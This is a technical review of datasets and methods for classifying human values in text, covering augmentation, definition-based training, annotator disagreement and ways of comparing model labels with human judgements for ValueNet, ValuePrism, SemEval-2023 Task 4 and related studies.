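Pairing a situation with a value drawn at random from another situation is an easy way to create "irrelevant" examples, and the label is usually right. "Gambling with my boss", for example, has little to do with the duty to care for a pet. But nobody checks whether the drawn value applies, so the data can contain false negatives, which are relevant values labeled "irrelevant". Values such as "Respect" are listed for many situations and are therefore drawn often. If GPT-4 listed "Professionalism" for the gambling example but not "Respect", drawing "Respect" would teach the model that respect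 for one's boss is irrelevant there. Near-synonyms also cause false negatives, because a situation listed with "Honesty" can be paired with "Truthfulness" as an irrelevant value.

The way of drawing the negatives also changes what the relevance score means. Suppose that there are equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant examples, and that a value comes up as a negative in proportion to how often GPT-4 lists it overall. Let q(v | s) be the chance that an item listed for situation s is the value v, and q(v) the same chance averaged over all situations. An ideally trained model would then return

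relevance = q(v | s) / (q(v | s) + q(v)).

The score measures how distinctive a value is for a situation, which is related to relevance but not the same. A value that GPT-4 lists three times as often for a situation as for the average one scores 0.75, whether the value is common or rare, and a value listed at the average rate scores 0.5. So if respect matters about equally in nearly every situation, its score will stay near 0.5, even though people would call it relevant each time.

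This may be one reason why Kaleido's relevance scores only loosely follow people's judgements. Sorensen and colleagues collected 18 judgements for each of 700 items and compared the share of people who found an item relevant with the model's score. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on model size. Even at 0.31, the score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in that share (0.31² ≈ 0.10). Another possible explanation is that most of the 700 items came from GPT-4's own lists, so nearly all of them were relevant to some degree and there was less variation to predict.

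The scores are still useful for filtering. The Kaleido system lists the values in a situation by generating 100 candidates, discarding those with low relevance scores and removing near-duplicates. Sorensen and colleagues asked people to compare its lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations, with two people judging each.

| Version of the 3-billion-weight system | Average number of items | Preferred to GPT-4 overall | Preferred for accuracy |
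|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.2 | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| Without the relevance filter | 11.2 | 51.9% | 64.3% |
| With the filter, set to list more | 11.1 | 58.0% | 69.0% |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison, because people tended to prefer longer lists and the lists in these rows are almost equally long. The filter added about six points overall and five on accuracy. With 400 judgements per version, a six-point gap is suggestive but could still be partly due to chance.

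This experiment tests the use of the scores, though, and doesn't compare borrowed negatives with any other kind. The researchers could have had people label a few thousand irrelevant values and trained a second model on those. With less work, they could have had people check as few as 200 of the borrowed negatives to estimate roughly how many were false. That rate matters most if a developer wants harder negatives. Drawing them from similar situations would give the model more practice with values that almost apply, but more of the negatives would be false.

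### Definitions as training text

Definitions of values are an appealing source of extra training text because each one is already labeled with the value it defines. SemEval-2023 Task 4, a competition to detect 20 values in arguments, gave all teams a description of each value. Of the 39 teams that submitted results, five used the descriptions (Kiesel, 2023, *Task 4. ValueEval*). Two of those teams used them in quite different ways.

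*Prodicus at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Moosavi Monazzah and Eetemadi, 2023) used a fixed template to turn the descriptions into 218 short sentences, such as "resulting in a stronger state is an example of having a safe country", which is labeled societal security. The researchers mixed k copies of each sentence into the 5,393 training arguments and tried values of k from 0 to 10. Their competition entry used k = 6, which adds 1,308 examples. The sentences don't resemble arguments, but the researchers hoped they would teach the model more of the vocabulary that goes with each value.

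| F1, in % | Arguments in the test set | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 1,576 | 42.6 → 43.3 | 43.0 → 45.2 |
| Nahj al-Balagha (Islamic religious texts) | 279 | 26.1 → 29.1 | 24.7 → 26.6 |
| *New York Times* editorials | 80 | 19.4 → 29.5 | 21.0 → 27.5 |

Scores were higher with the added definitions in all six comparisons, but the largest gains are the least reliable because they come from the smallest test set, the *New York Times* arguments. Three of the 20 values never occur in that set, and six others apparently occur only once each, judging by the scores of a program that always answers "present". On one of those six, interpersonal conformity, the organisers' BERT scored 0 and the team's submitted RoBERTa scored 1.0, probably by getting a single argument right. That one argument adds about six points to an average over 17 values, nearly as much as RoBERTa's whole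 gain on this test set.

On the main test set, the gains are 0.7 and 2.2 points, some of which may come from longer training. The researchers trained every model for ten passes through its data, so at k = 6 a model gets about 24% more training steps than one without the added sentences. Repeating 1,308 ordinary arguments instead of adding the sentences would have shown how much the extra steps alone improve the scores.

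Fang, Fang and Nguyen (2023), in *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, put the definitions into the model's input. They rewrote each one in a standard form, such as "It is important to have a good time" for hedonism, and paired it with every premise in the training data. They then trained BERT to predict whether the premise implies the statement. For a new premise, the system makes a yes-or-no prediction for each statement about a value, averages the predictions and reports the value if the average exceeds a cut-off.

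Each pair inherits its label from the original argument, which is only roughly correct. For example, the statements for achievement cover ambition, success, capability, intellect and courage. An argument about success has the achievement label, so the model also learns that the argument implies courage is important.

The best of the team's four models reached a macro-F1 of 0.45 on the main test set, compared with 0.39 for the organisers' BERT. The gains were large on some rare values, with F1 rising from 0.05 to 0.22 on stimulation and from 0.07 to 0.19 on humility. F1 on personal security fell from 0.74 to 0.70. However, unlike the organisers' BERT, this model weights rare labels more heavily, takes only the premise as input, and uses a cut-off that the researchers chose on validation data. Moving the cut-off can raise macro-F1 by a few points without any added text, as DeBERTa's results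 on the 2024 competition data showed.

On the religious texts, the result depends on how one calculates macro-F1. Fang and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the 20 values, and by that measure their best model beat the organisers' BERT by 0.254 to 0.216. The organisers averaged precision and recall over the 20 values, then combined the two averages into one F1. By that measure, none of the four models beat BERT, and two tied at 0.28. The evidence that definitions help a model with unfamiliar kinds of text is therefore weak.

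The wording of the definitions also mattered. The best model on the main test set used the instructions the annotators had seen, while the best on the religious texts used questions from psychological surveys. Fang and colleagues suggest that the annotation instructions capture more directly how people labelled the data, which would help only on similar data.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained models with between one and ten randomly drawn statements defining each value. Two statements per value gave the highest score on the main test set, 0.458, slightly above the 0.450 with all of them, and required about 90% less computation. Scores fell as the number rose to four and then levelled off. If the gain came from the quantity of added training pairs, scores should have risen with the number of statements. But the researchers kept most training settings fixed throughout, and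 these may have suited some numbers of statements better than others.

Adding knowledge when the model is used leaves the training data unchanged. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) does this for the 19 narrower values in political texts. In its tests with prompted language models, the program inserts retrieved background knowledge before the text and otherwise keeps the prompt's structure the same, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in the results to the added knowledge.

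### Rewritten and generated text

Paraphrasing is an easy way to add variety, but it assumes that the original label still applies. Small changes in wording can make a value label wrong. "Giving food to a hungry man" could become "feeding a starving stranger", which fits universalism better than benevolence, or "feeding a hungry friend", which fits benevolence better. A label for general kindness would still be correct after either change, but a label for one of Schwartz's ten values might not be. Paraphrasing can also remove the cue for valence. If "pretending to forgive my sister" becomes "forgiving my sister", the benevolence label should change from −1 to +1. The risk of such errors justifies the human validation of the DAISY dataset, which consists of paraphrased scenarios.

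Using arguments or scenarios that other researchers have labelled also adds variety, but the labels need converting to a common scheme. To train on both ValueNet and ValueArg, van der Meer and colleagues had to map ValueArg's 20 values to ten and discard valence.

Language models can write entirely new examples. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to generate about 8,000 for EAVIT's small model, one and a half times the 5,400 human-labelled arguments they started with. They did this in two ways, each of which supplied about half of the new data:

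- **Imitation.** The prompt contained eight labelled arguments with explanations, and GPT-4o-mini wrote more like them, including the labels.
- **Targeted generation.** The researchers picked the rarest values, took combinations of labels that occur in the real data, and gave GPT-4o-mini the definitions. It then wrote a text to fit them.

In the targeted half, as in ValuePilot's pipeline, the label is chosen before the text is generated, so the text may fail to express the intended value or may express unintended ones. Zhu and colleagues discarded obvious errors and used a standard measure of word overlap to remove near-copies. They describe the generated data as high quality but report no human check of how many labels are correct.

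The small model's F1 on the competition's human-labelled test set rose from 0.45 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.57 with all the changes combined. That matches the score of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the extra data, when it reasoned about one value at a time. But the 12-point gain also includes the effects of training on explanations and definitions. The researchers trained intermediate versions, adding first the explanations, then the imitated examples and then the targeted ones. They published those results only as a plot, from which they conclude that both explanations and generated data help.

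Even exact figures would not show whether targeting rare values is better than simply generating more text, because the version with targeted examples also has 4,000 more examples than the version before it. A model trained on 8,000 imitated examples would show which is better.

Language models can also label existing text. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) used one to rate how important each of Schwartz's ten values was to every ValuePrism item and its explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5, and kept the values that scored 4 or 5. A score of 1 means that the text opposes the value and 2 means that the value is absent, so the resulting labels don't distinguish opposition from irrelevance.

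Their check of these labels is more thorough than most. They drew 300 items for each value, 3,000 in all, and asked ten psychologists to judge whether the value fitted. Each psychologist judged a tenth of the items for every value, so one person's unusual reading of, say, tradition couldn't dominate the results for that value. However, the sample contains only items to which the model had assigned the value, so the check can reveal wrong labels but not missing ones.

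### Testing whether augmentation helps

A fair test of augmentation needs a fixed test set that people have labelled and that contains no augmented examples. If the test set changes along with the training data, a better score may reflect an easier test. A better score may also reflect closer imitation of a model if that model labelled the test set.

The second is a control with the same number of ordinary examples, because almost any extra data can help, as can the additional training steps it brings. With ValueNet's 16,030 training scenarios, a researcher could set 4,000 aside and train three models: one on the remaining 12,030, one on those plus the 4,000 ordinary scenarios, and one on those plus 4,000 augmented ones. If the ordinary scenarios raised macro-F1 by two points and the augmented ones by one, the augmented examples would have helped about half as much as human-labelled ones.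 A fourth model, trained on the 12,030 with 4,000 of them repeated, would show the effect of longer training.

The third is a separate result for each label. DistilBERT's accuracy is 0.60 on both the original and the augmented versions of ValueNet, but its F1 on +1 fell from 0.47 to 0.41 with augmentation, which matters to someone searching for actions that promote a value.

| Study | Before and after on one human-labelled test set | Control with ordinary examples | Results for each label |
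|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Probably | No | Yes |
| Sorensen and colleagues (borrowed negatives) | No | No | No |
| Moosavi Monazzah and Eetemadi | Yes | No | Partly, as a plot |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes, against the organisers' BERT | No | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly, as a plot |

None of the five papers has this control, so their results can't separate the effect of what the researchers added from the effect of how much they added. Fang and colleagues come closest, because they varied the number of definitions and found that using more definitions was not better.

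For ValueNet's augmented version, the control should also match the labels. All of the added scenarios are labelled 0, so they changed the label mix as well as the content of the training data. The control should be a model trained with the same number of extra scenarios, all of which at least three workers had called unrelated. If that model's recall on +1 fell as much as BERT's did, the cause would be the changed mix, and the share correction or a different cut-off might recover most of the loss. If it fell much less, the cause would be teaching the model that contested values are irrelevant. The test set has about 385 scenarios labelled +1, so chance variation in recall is roughly five points either way, small enough to detect a drop like BERT's 11 points.

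## Disagreement between annotators and what the labels measure

ValueNet's workers reached a kappa of only 0.48. How to treat their disagreement depends on its cause. Collecting more votes will identify the right label if some workers clicked carelessly, but if they understood a value such as benevolence differently, it will only measure more precisely how many workers hold each view.

### Four reasons to disagree

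Annotators may disagree because they fill in missing context differently. One reader of "Giving food to a hungry man" pictures a neighbour and another pictures a stranger, so they choose different labels even though they agree on what benevolence is. Values also overlap, so two people can notice the same motive but assign it to different values. Some annotators understand a value differently, as when benevolence means kindness to one and honesty to another. Some don't read the question properly.

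| Possible cause | How to test for it | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Add the missing detail and ask again | Agreement rises |
| Overlapping values | Let annotators mark several values | People who chose different neighbouring values now mark both |
| Different readings of the value | Ask the same people about many scenarios | Each person differs from the others in a consistent direction |
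| Careless work | Hide questions with obvious answers among the rest | Some people get them wrong |

Asking annotators the same question twice is a less reliable test of their effort, because a careful annotator may picture a neighbour the first time and a stranger the second, and so give different answers.

Carelessness could account for all the disagreement between ValueNet's annotators. Suppose every worker knows the right label, gives it with probability c and otherwise picks one of the three labels at random. If the labels are equally common, kappa equals c², because two workers agree beyond chance only when both pay attention. A kappa of 0.48 requires c ≈ 0.69, so workers would be guessing 31% of the time. Since two thirds of guesses are wrong, they would fail about one in five obvious questions. Qiu and colleagues hid such questions in the task, so the failure rate on them would show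 whether this explanation is realistic.

Values overlap in Schwartz's theory, and the overlap appears even in the surveys psychologists use to measure them. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, gave people the 21-question Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which each question is written for one of the ten values. On average, answers to a single question correlated with people's scores on 2.62 values.

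### Testing the labels against people's own values

Han and colleagues also used the questionnaire to test ValueNet's labels. They picked 20 scenarios at random and, for each one, asked 40 people whether they would do or say it. The idea is that if an act reflects benevolence, people who care more about benevolence should be more likely to say yes. The researchers counted a scenario as linked to a value if the correlation between the answers and people's scores on that value was stronger than 0.3, in either direction, and statistically significant at the 5% level.

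Nine of the 20 scenarios were linked to at least one value, but only one of the 20 (5%) was linked to the value ValueNet assigns it. ValueNet lists "I bought her gifts from Amazon Prime" under universalism, but people who valued universalism were less likely to say they would do it. A similar test of FULCRA, a dataset that maps conversations with chatbots to Schwartz's values, used a five-point scale instead of yes or no. Eleven of its 20 items were linked to at least one value, and two (10%) were linked to the expected one. Han and colleagues conclude that the other labels probably reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes.

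The test is too weak to support that conclusion. With 40 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, the test will detect it only about half the time, and if it is 0.2, about a quarter of the time. By the standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 people, although the researchers say 46 is enough in the main part of their study.

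Chance alone would also produce about as many links as the nine they found. Each scenario has ten correlations, one per value, and each has a 5% chance of being significant even if the answers are unrelated to values. If the ten were independent, the probability of at least one false link would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or eight scenarios out of 20. The true figure is somewhat lower because scores on neighbouring values tend to rise and fall together. Chance would also link about one scenario in 20 to its listed value, and they found one such match. These results are therefore poor evidence that the scenarios express values other than the ones ValueNet lists.

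What an act expresses is also different from who would do it. If nearly everyone said they would give food to a hungry man, their answers would hardly vary and so couldn't correlate much with anything, even though the act plainly reflects concern for others. Answers about buying gifts from Amazon Prime, by contrast, would depend on whether a person has a subscription.

The comparison has a further problem if the researchers looked only at the listed values and ignored the utility labels. Based on the earlier estimate of ValueNet's label mix, a random sample of 20 scenarios would include about seven that should have no link to their listed value and ten that should have a negative link. If ValueNet labels the Amazon scenario −1 under universalism, the negative correlation supports the label.

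Even text written to express a particular value rarely passes this kind of test. When Han and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to write responses that each expressed a chosen value, only 11.25% aligned with it. They then stopped targeting specific values and built their benchmark from 520 pairs of questions and varied responses, using the correlations as labels. Of 5,200 possible correlations with Schwartz's values, 549 were significant and above 0.3, but chance would account for more than 200 of these.

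Some of the resulting labels are odd as descriptions of a text. One response begins "Love combines emotional connection, shared experiences, and intentional dedication." People who found it similar to their own thoughts tended to score higher on power (0.33) and lower on benevolence (−0.31). Few readers would say that the sentence expresses power, so the label, if it isn't just noise, describes the people who agree with the response.

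The test shows that nobody should assume ValueNet's labels reveal the values of people who would do the act. This matters to researchers who want to infer a person's priorities from their behaviour, or a chatbot's priorities from the scenarios it endorses. The test doesn't show that 95% of the labels are wrong about the acts. With only 20 scenarios, the true rate of matches could be as high as about 25%. A stronger test would use scenarios people disagree about, ask at least 85 people about each, and test only the listed value, in the direction the utility label predicts.

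### The view that there is no single correct label

Some researchers hold that disagreement about values is information about the annotators, and that averaging the labels loses it. The largest study of this kind is *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts from the social network X. They scored how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 narrower Schwartz values, on a scale from 0 to 6. The final data cover 5,211 posts, most with several raters. Participants first practised on four posts and then had to get at least two of four test questions right.

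Agreement between annotators was low. The average rank correlation was 0.20 between two people's ratings of the same post, and 0.26 between one person's ratings and the average of the others'. In one example, all the annotators thought a post about invisible disabilities expressed concern for others and not tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

Epstein and colleagues point out that the 0.20 correlation understates how much people agree. Most ratings are 0, so small differences can reorder the whole list of values. If two people each find one weakly expressed value in a post, but not the same one, they agree on 17 of 19 ratings, but their correlation is about −0.06. If both find no values, the correlation is undefined and the post is excluded from the average.

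On average, an annotator's rating differed by 1.1 points from the average of the others' ratings. The gap was 1.6 for humility and for caring but only 0.4 for personal security. Personal security may be easier to recognise, or it may rarely appear in posts, in which case most annotators would agree simply by giving it a 0.

The best evidence that people read values differently is that their own priorities predicted some of their ratings. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how much a person held the value predicted how they rated posts for it. Chance would produce about one such result. Careless clicking wouldn't explain the pattern, though some of it might come from people who use the high end of every scale.

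If the differences are consistent, a model should be able to predict them. Epstein and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4o on posts where people largely agreed. For each value, they then trained a small model that adjusts GPT-4o's ratings to one person, using that person's answers to 25 calibration questions. They chose these questions because they had sharply divided people in a pilot study. The average correlation with individuals' ratings rose from 0.294 for the shared model to 0.334 for the personalised one.

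This gain is real but small, and may be smaller for new users. The researchers kept the test posts out of training but not the people who rated them, so a model could learn to recognise someone from their 25 calibration answers and use what it learned from their other ratings. Testing on people kept out of training entirely would show how well the calibration questions work by themselves.

*Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict which values a person would label in a text from the sentiment, emotions, argument and topic (SEAT) that person had labelled in it. Five computer science students labelled all of these in 50 comments from a Dutch survey on energy policy. Fleiss' kappa was 0.51 for topic but 0.014 for values, which is almost exactly chance agreement. The instructions probably lowered agreement, because they reminded the students that the judgements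 were subjective and should reflect their own perspectives. The students also had 54 detailed values to choose from, which the researchers later grouped into 20.

The researchers then prompted Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, to predict each student's value labels. The table shows the micro-F1 scores from the published results, averaged over the five students.

| Information about the student in the prompt | Average F1 |
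|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| All four SEAT labels for the comment itself | 0.24 |
| Topic labels for the comment and nine similar ones | 0.22 |
| Emotion labels for the comment and nine similar ones | 0.25 |
| All four SEAT labels for the comment and nine similar ones | 0.35 |

Results improved for all five students with the full set of labels and examples. The best single score was 0.44, for the student who knew most about value annotation. But the SEAT labels also describe the text, so they might help the model predict anyone's value labels. The experiment did not test whether one student's SEAT labels predict another student's values equally well. If they do, the model has learned about the comments rather than the student. With only five students and 50 comments, even a clear difference between using a student's own labels and using another's would need to be replicated.

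### High agreement with detailed instructions

Other teams have reached much higher agreement. For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, two annotators marked which of Schwartz's ten values a text expressed and whether it encouraged, discouraged or only discussed each one. Their kappa was 0.75 for whether a value was present and 0.81 when stance counted too. If both figures come from the same texts, the annotators disagreed mostly about whether a value was present, and rarely about stance once both had found one.

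In *MAVEN*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had eight trained annotators score 600 items, each with an image and a text, on six societal values, such as peace, justice and freedom. The scale ran from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for strong support. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.76 for justice to 0.88 for development. Annotators could easily disagree about how to score content that shows a violation in order to oppose it. One of the scoring rules settles this by giving such content a positive score, so a report condemning torture counts as supporting justice.

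| Study | Annotators | Preparation | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobrinoiu and colleagues | 5 | Read the texts and labels beforehand | Any of 54 values, later grouped into 20 | Kappa 0.01 |
| Epstein and colleagues | 1,079 | Four practice posts and a short test | Strength of 19 values, 0 to 6 | Rank correlation 0.20 |
| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | 2 | Probably some joint calibration | Presence and stance of ten values | Kappa 0.75 and 0.81 |
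| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Training on the rules and joint review of the benchmark | Six societal values, −2 to +2 | Kappa 0.76 to 0.88 |

These results are compatible because the studies differ in so many ways, and rank correlation isn't on the same scale as kappa. Training is one likely reason for the gap. People who trained on a few practice posts still disagreed widely, whereas the MAVEN annotators spent several days reviewing items and discussing the difficult ones with a senior colleague. Written rules alone may not be enough to produce agreement. Three models given MAVEN's scoring rules as a prompt reached a kappa of only 0.29 with each other, though models may apply such rules less reliably than people do.

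The choice of items probably raised MAVEN's figures as well. Zhao and colleagues drew the 600 items from a benchmark of 1,157 that the same eight people had already checked. The annotators didn't see the models' labels the second time, but they may have remembered what the group had decided. Their agreement on new items could be considerably lower.

Broader questions with clearer boundaries are also easier for annotators. A MAVEN annotator never has to decide whether a kind act shows caring or dependability. People differed widely on that distinction in the posts from X. Kappa was 0.58 for the Russian texts that Chetvergov and colleagues used, where annotators had to choose one of ten neighbouring values.

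The published figures aren't enough to work out how much each of these three causes contributes to the gap. An experiment could measure this by giving all annotators the same new items and randomly varying the length of training and the number of values. It should also train two teams separately. If annotators agree within each team but the teams disagree with each other, the training has created a convention specific to each team. That can still be useful, because developers often need labels that follow a stated rule. But a high kappa within one team doesn't show that people outside it would interpret the value the same way.

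### Which labels to train on

Suppose ten people label the lie to the friend for benevolence. Five answer +1, one answers 0 and four answer −1. A developer can train a model on the most common label, on the shares of all three labels, or on each person's answer separately.

**The majority label** here is +1, and the model learns to give it with full confidence. This is reasonable if the minority made mistakes, or if the developer wants one rule for everyone. With few annotators, though, the majority can depend on who happened to answer. If 60% of people think an act promotes a value and 40% think it violates it, at least three of four random annotators will choose the more common view 48% of the time and the less common one 18% of the time. When at least three agree on such an act, the label would be the less common view more than a quarter of the time.

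**The distribution of labels** keeps the shares of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If q is the share of people who gave a label and p is the model's probability for it, cross-entropy becomes

L = −Σ q ln p,

which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares. The model can then distinguish a contested act from an unrelated one, unlike ValueNet's augmented version, which labels both 0. A regression model would lose the distinction again, with a score of 0.1 for the lie. The shares also don't explain themselves. A split of 5 to 4 looks the same whether it comes from different readings of benevolence or from carelessness, so the checks on effort are still necessary.

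Predicting each annotator's label separately shows how each person would judge an action, but it requires many labels from each of them. If ValueNet's 443 qualified workers had split the work equally, each would have labelled about 190 scenarios, fewer than 20 per value. A new user has no labels and would have to answer calibration questions first.

*Labels have Human Values* proposes a compromise in which the model learns one adjustment for each group of labels that share a perspective. The groups can be based on Schwartz's values, the reasons annotators give, or the annotators' backgrounds. Training also penalises the model if its average prediction for a group differs from that group's actual labels. The aim is for the model to be calibrated within every group, so that labels it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

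The researchers compared several methods on a dataset of 990 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 60 people, and grouped the ratings by the raters' backgrounds. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). A calibration slope below 1 means the model is overconfident. The last column shows how close the predictions come to minority labels, where 1 is the best score.

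| Method | AUC | Calibration slope | Closeness to minority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| One prediction per annotator, then averaged | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| One prediction per group | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Group adjustments with calibration | 0.76 | 1.02 | 0.68 |

Training on every annotator's ratings instead of the majority rating raised AUC by four points, even though the model then averaged its predictions into one answer for everyone. The two group methods have an advantage because they are given the background of the person whose rating they predict. This information alone added only one more point, so most of the last method's gain seems to come from how it uses the groups. These ratings concern safety, and results might differ for value labels.

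The researchers also report that AUC on ValuePrism rose from 0.72 with majority labels to 0.89 with groups based on Schwartz's values. This gain has little to do with disagreement between annotators, because GPT-4 produced all the labels, and labels for the same situation can differ just because they concern different values. Taking a majority across them combines answers to separate questions. A value model avoids this problem because its input names the value.

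The best option depends on who will rely on the answer. A company that screens actions against a written policy can train annotators on the policy and use the majority label. A system that refers contested cases to a person needs the distribution of labels. It makes sense for a personal assistant to predict its own user's reading, if the user will answer enough questions. With groups, somebody has to decide whose perspective applies each time the model is used. For the lie, that could be the person telling it or the friend who hears it, and they may disagree about what counts as benevolent.

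## Comparing model judgements with people's

Researchers commonly use four designs to compare a model's labels with those of people who disagree with each other. The same model can do well on one design and badly on another. Luo and colleagues instead tested whether a model chooses the same actions as people, using 40 participants.

| Design | Measure | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
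|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against a majority label | How often the model returns the label that most annotators chose | The model finds the most common reading | Whether it can tell clear cases from contested ones |
| Ratings of the model's output | How often people accept a label they see | The labels are defensible | Whether people would have chosen them unprompted |
| Correlation with shares | Whether the score rises with the share of people who choose a label | The model ranks cases by how many people agree | Whether the scores are too high or too low overall |
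| Error compared with one annotator's | Whether the model or a single person is closer to a group's average | The model predicts the group better than one person does | Whether a cautious guess would have done as well |

### Accuracy against a majority label

Most of the ValueNet results use this design. BERT's accuracy of 0.61 is hard to interpret without knowing how often a person would match the same labels. The labelling workers' own match rate can't fill that gap, because the agreement filter largely determines it. The filter kept only scenarios where at least three of the four votes matched, so the workers agree with the final labels at least 75% of the time on average, however careless they were. If all four had voted at random, eight of every nine surviving scenarios would have a 3–1 vote and the ninth a 4–0 vote, and the workers would match 78% of the labels.

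A fair benchmark needs a fifth worker, who didn't vote on the test scenarios, to label them. Reporting accuracy separately for 4–0 and 3–1 votes would also help, because it would show whether a model fails mostly on scenarios that people also find hard. If it fails equally often on both kinds of vote, it has some other problem.

### People's ratings of the model's output

Sorensen and colleagues showed crowdworkers 700 values, rights and duties from ValuePrism's test set, each with a model's valence label, and asked whether the label was right. The workers accepted 92.0% of the labels from the 3-billion-parameter version of Kaleido and 93.1% of GPT-4's. With 700 items, a difference of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance.

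The table compares these ratings with the other tests of Kaleido. The "matches" columns give the share of test examples on which the model gave the same label as the dataset, whose labels come from GPT-4.

| Number of weights | Valence: matches | Valence: people accept | Relevance: matches | Relevance: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 59.7% | 72.3% | 66.0% | 0.28 |
| 220 million | 74.5% | 86.3% | 83.5% | 0.30 |
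| 770 million | 79.2% | 90.3% | 87.2% | 0.31 |
| 3 billion | 80.8% | 92.0% | 88.4% | 0.30 |
| 11 billion | 81.9% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 0.25 |

People accept two different valence labels for at least about 4% of items, so an acceptance rate of 92% isn't the same as an accuracy of 92%. The 3-billion-weight model and GPT-4 give different labels for 19.2% of items. If people accepted only one label per item, they would reject at least one of the two models' labels on each of those items. But the two models' rejection rates add up to only 8.0% + 6.9% = 14.9%. The 4% difference is approximate because the 19.2% comes from the whole test set and the rejection rates come from 700 items. It isn't surprising that people sometimes accept both labels, since one possible label is "either", which few people would call wrong for an action they think a value supports.

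This supports the earlier point about ValuePrism's quality check, that people may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Independent labels would have recorded such disagreements.

The wording of the question also matters. Sorensen and colleagues asked roughly 610 Americans whether they personally agreed with 683 of ValuePrism's items. On average, they agreed 81% of the time, compared with 91% approval in the quality check. For example, only 8% agreed that a duty of gratitude might be a reason to tip one's landlord. In 30% of cases, people also said the list had missed a perspective they held, compared with 0.35% in the quality check, though many didn't name it.

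A researcher can make acceptance more informative by mixing in labels that are known to be wrong. Suppose people accept a share *a* of correct labels and a share *b* of wrong ones. If they accept a share *A* of the model's labels, then

accuracy = (A − b) / (a − b).

If people accept 92% of the model's labels (A = 0.92) and 98% of its correct ones (a = 0.98), the model's accuracy is 92% if they accept one wrong label in five, but 84% if they accept three in five.

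### Correlation with the share of people who agree

Sorensen and colleagues used this design for relevance, with 18 independent judgements per item. They found the weak correlations reported earlier (0.30 for the version with 3 billion weights).

The contrast between 92.0% and the 0.30 correlation is only partly an effect of the design, because the first figure is about valence and the second is about relevance. But there is a similar contrast within relevance, since the same model matches 88.4% of the dataset's relevance labels. Many of those examples are easy, while the correlation depends on ordering items that are nearly all relevant to some degree.

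The models' ranking also depends on the design. The largest model is best in the first three columns of the table and worst in the last. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that its relevance scores are overconfident. Chance could also explain the difference, since a correlation of 0.30 over 700 items has a margin of error of about 0.07.

The correlation may be low partly because a share based on 18 people is uncertain. If 90% of all people would call an item relevant, the share among 18 will typically be off by about seven points. Even a perfect model would then reach a correlation of only about 0.82 if the true shares vary by about ten points between items, or about 0.58 if they vary by five. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Splitting the 18 annotators into two groups of nine and correlating the groups' shares would show how consistent people are on these items.

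Correlation also doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If a model scores three items 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and 70%, 80% and 90% of people respectively find them relevant, the correlation is perfect, but a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all three.

### The model's error compared with one person's

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used GPT-4o to rate posts from X on the 19 narrower Schwartz values, from 0 (not expressed) to 6 (strongly expressed). The prompt contained a definition of each value and two worked examples. To check the ratings, the researchers used 4,562 posts from the collection by Epstein and colleagues, each with at least four annotators. (Their appendix gives the number as 4,503.)

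The model's ratings differed from the consensus (the mean of the annotators' ratings) by 0.95 points on average, and a single person's differed by 1.07. People were closer to the consensus than the model on three values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues list these as stimulation, hedonism and achievement, but their table has personal security instead of hedonism.

| Value | One person's error | Model's error |
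|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Achievement | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Personal security | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Hedonism | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| All 19 values | 1.07 | 0.95 |

The researchers measured the model's error against the mean rating of all *n* annotators, but each person's error against the mean of the other *n* − 1. Excluding each person's own rating is correct, since otherwise they would partly be compared with themselves. But a mean of three ratings is less stable than a mean of four, so each person has a slightly harder target to match than the model does.

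The effect is easiest to calculate for squared errors. Let σ² be the variance of people's ratings of the same post, and let b² be the model's average squared distance from the mean of a very large group. The expected squared errors are then

model: b² + σ²/n

person: σ² + σ²/(n − 1).

The published root-mean-square errors (the square roots of the average squared errors) are 1.45 for the model and 1.74 for a person. If every post had four annotators, σ² would be about 2.27 and b² about 1.53. Comparing the model with three people instead of four would raise its error from 1.45 to √(1.53 + 2.27/3) ≈ 1.51, still well below 1.74. The increase would be smaller for posts with more annotators, and some had up to ten. The difference in group size therefore doesn't explain the model's lower error.

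A bigger limitation is that one person's error includes the effect of that person's own way of reading posts, the σ² in the second formula. Suppose four people rate a post's humility as 0, 0, 3 and 5. Their mean is 2, and on average each person is 2.67 points from the mean of the other three. A program that always returns 0 is only 2 points from the consensus, so its error is lower than the average person's even though it never reads the post. Because most ratings in this collection are 0, it would be useful to add such a program's error to the table.

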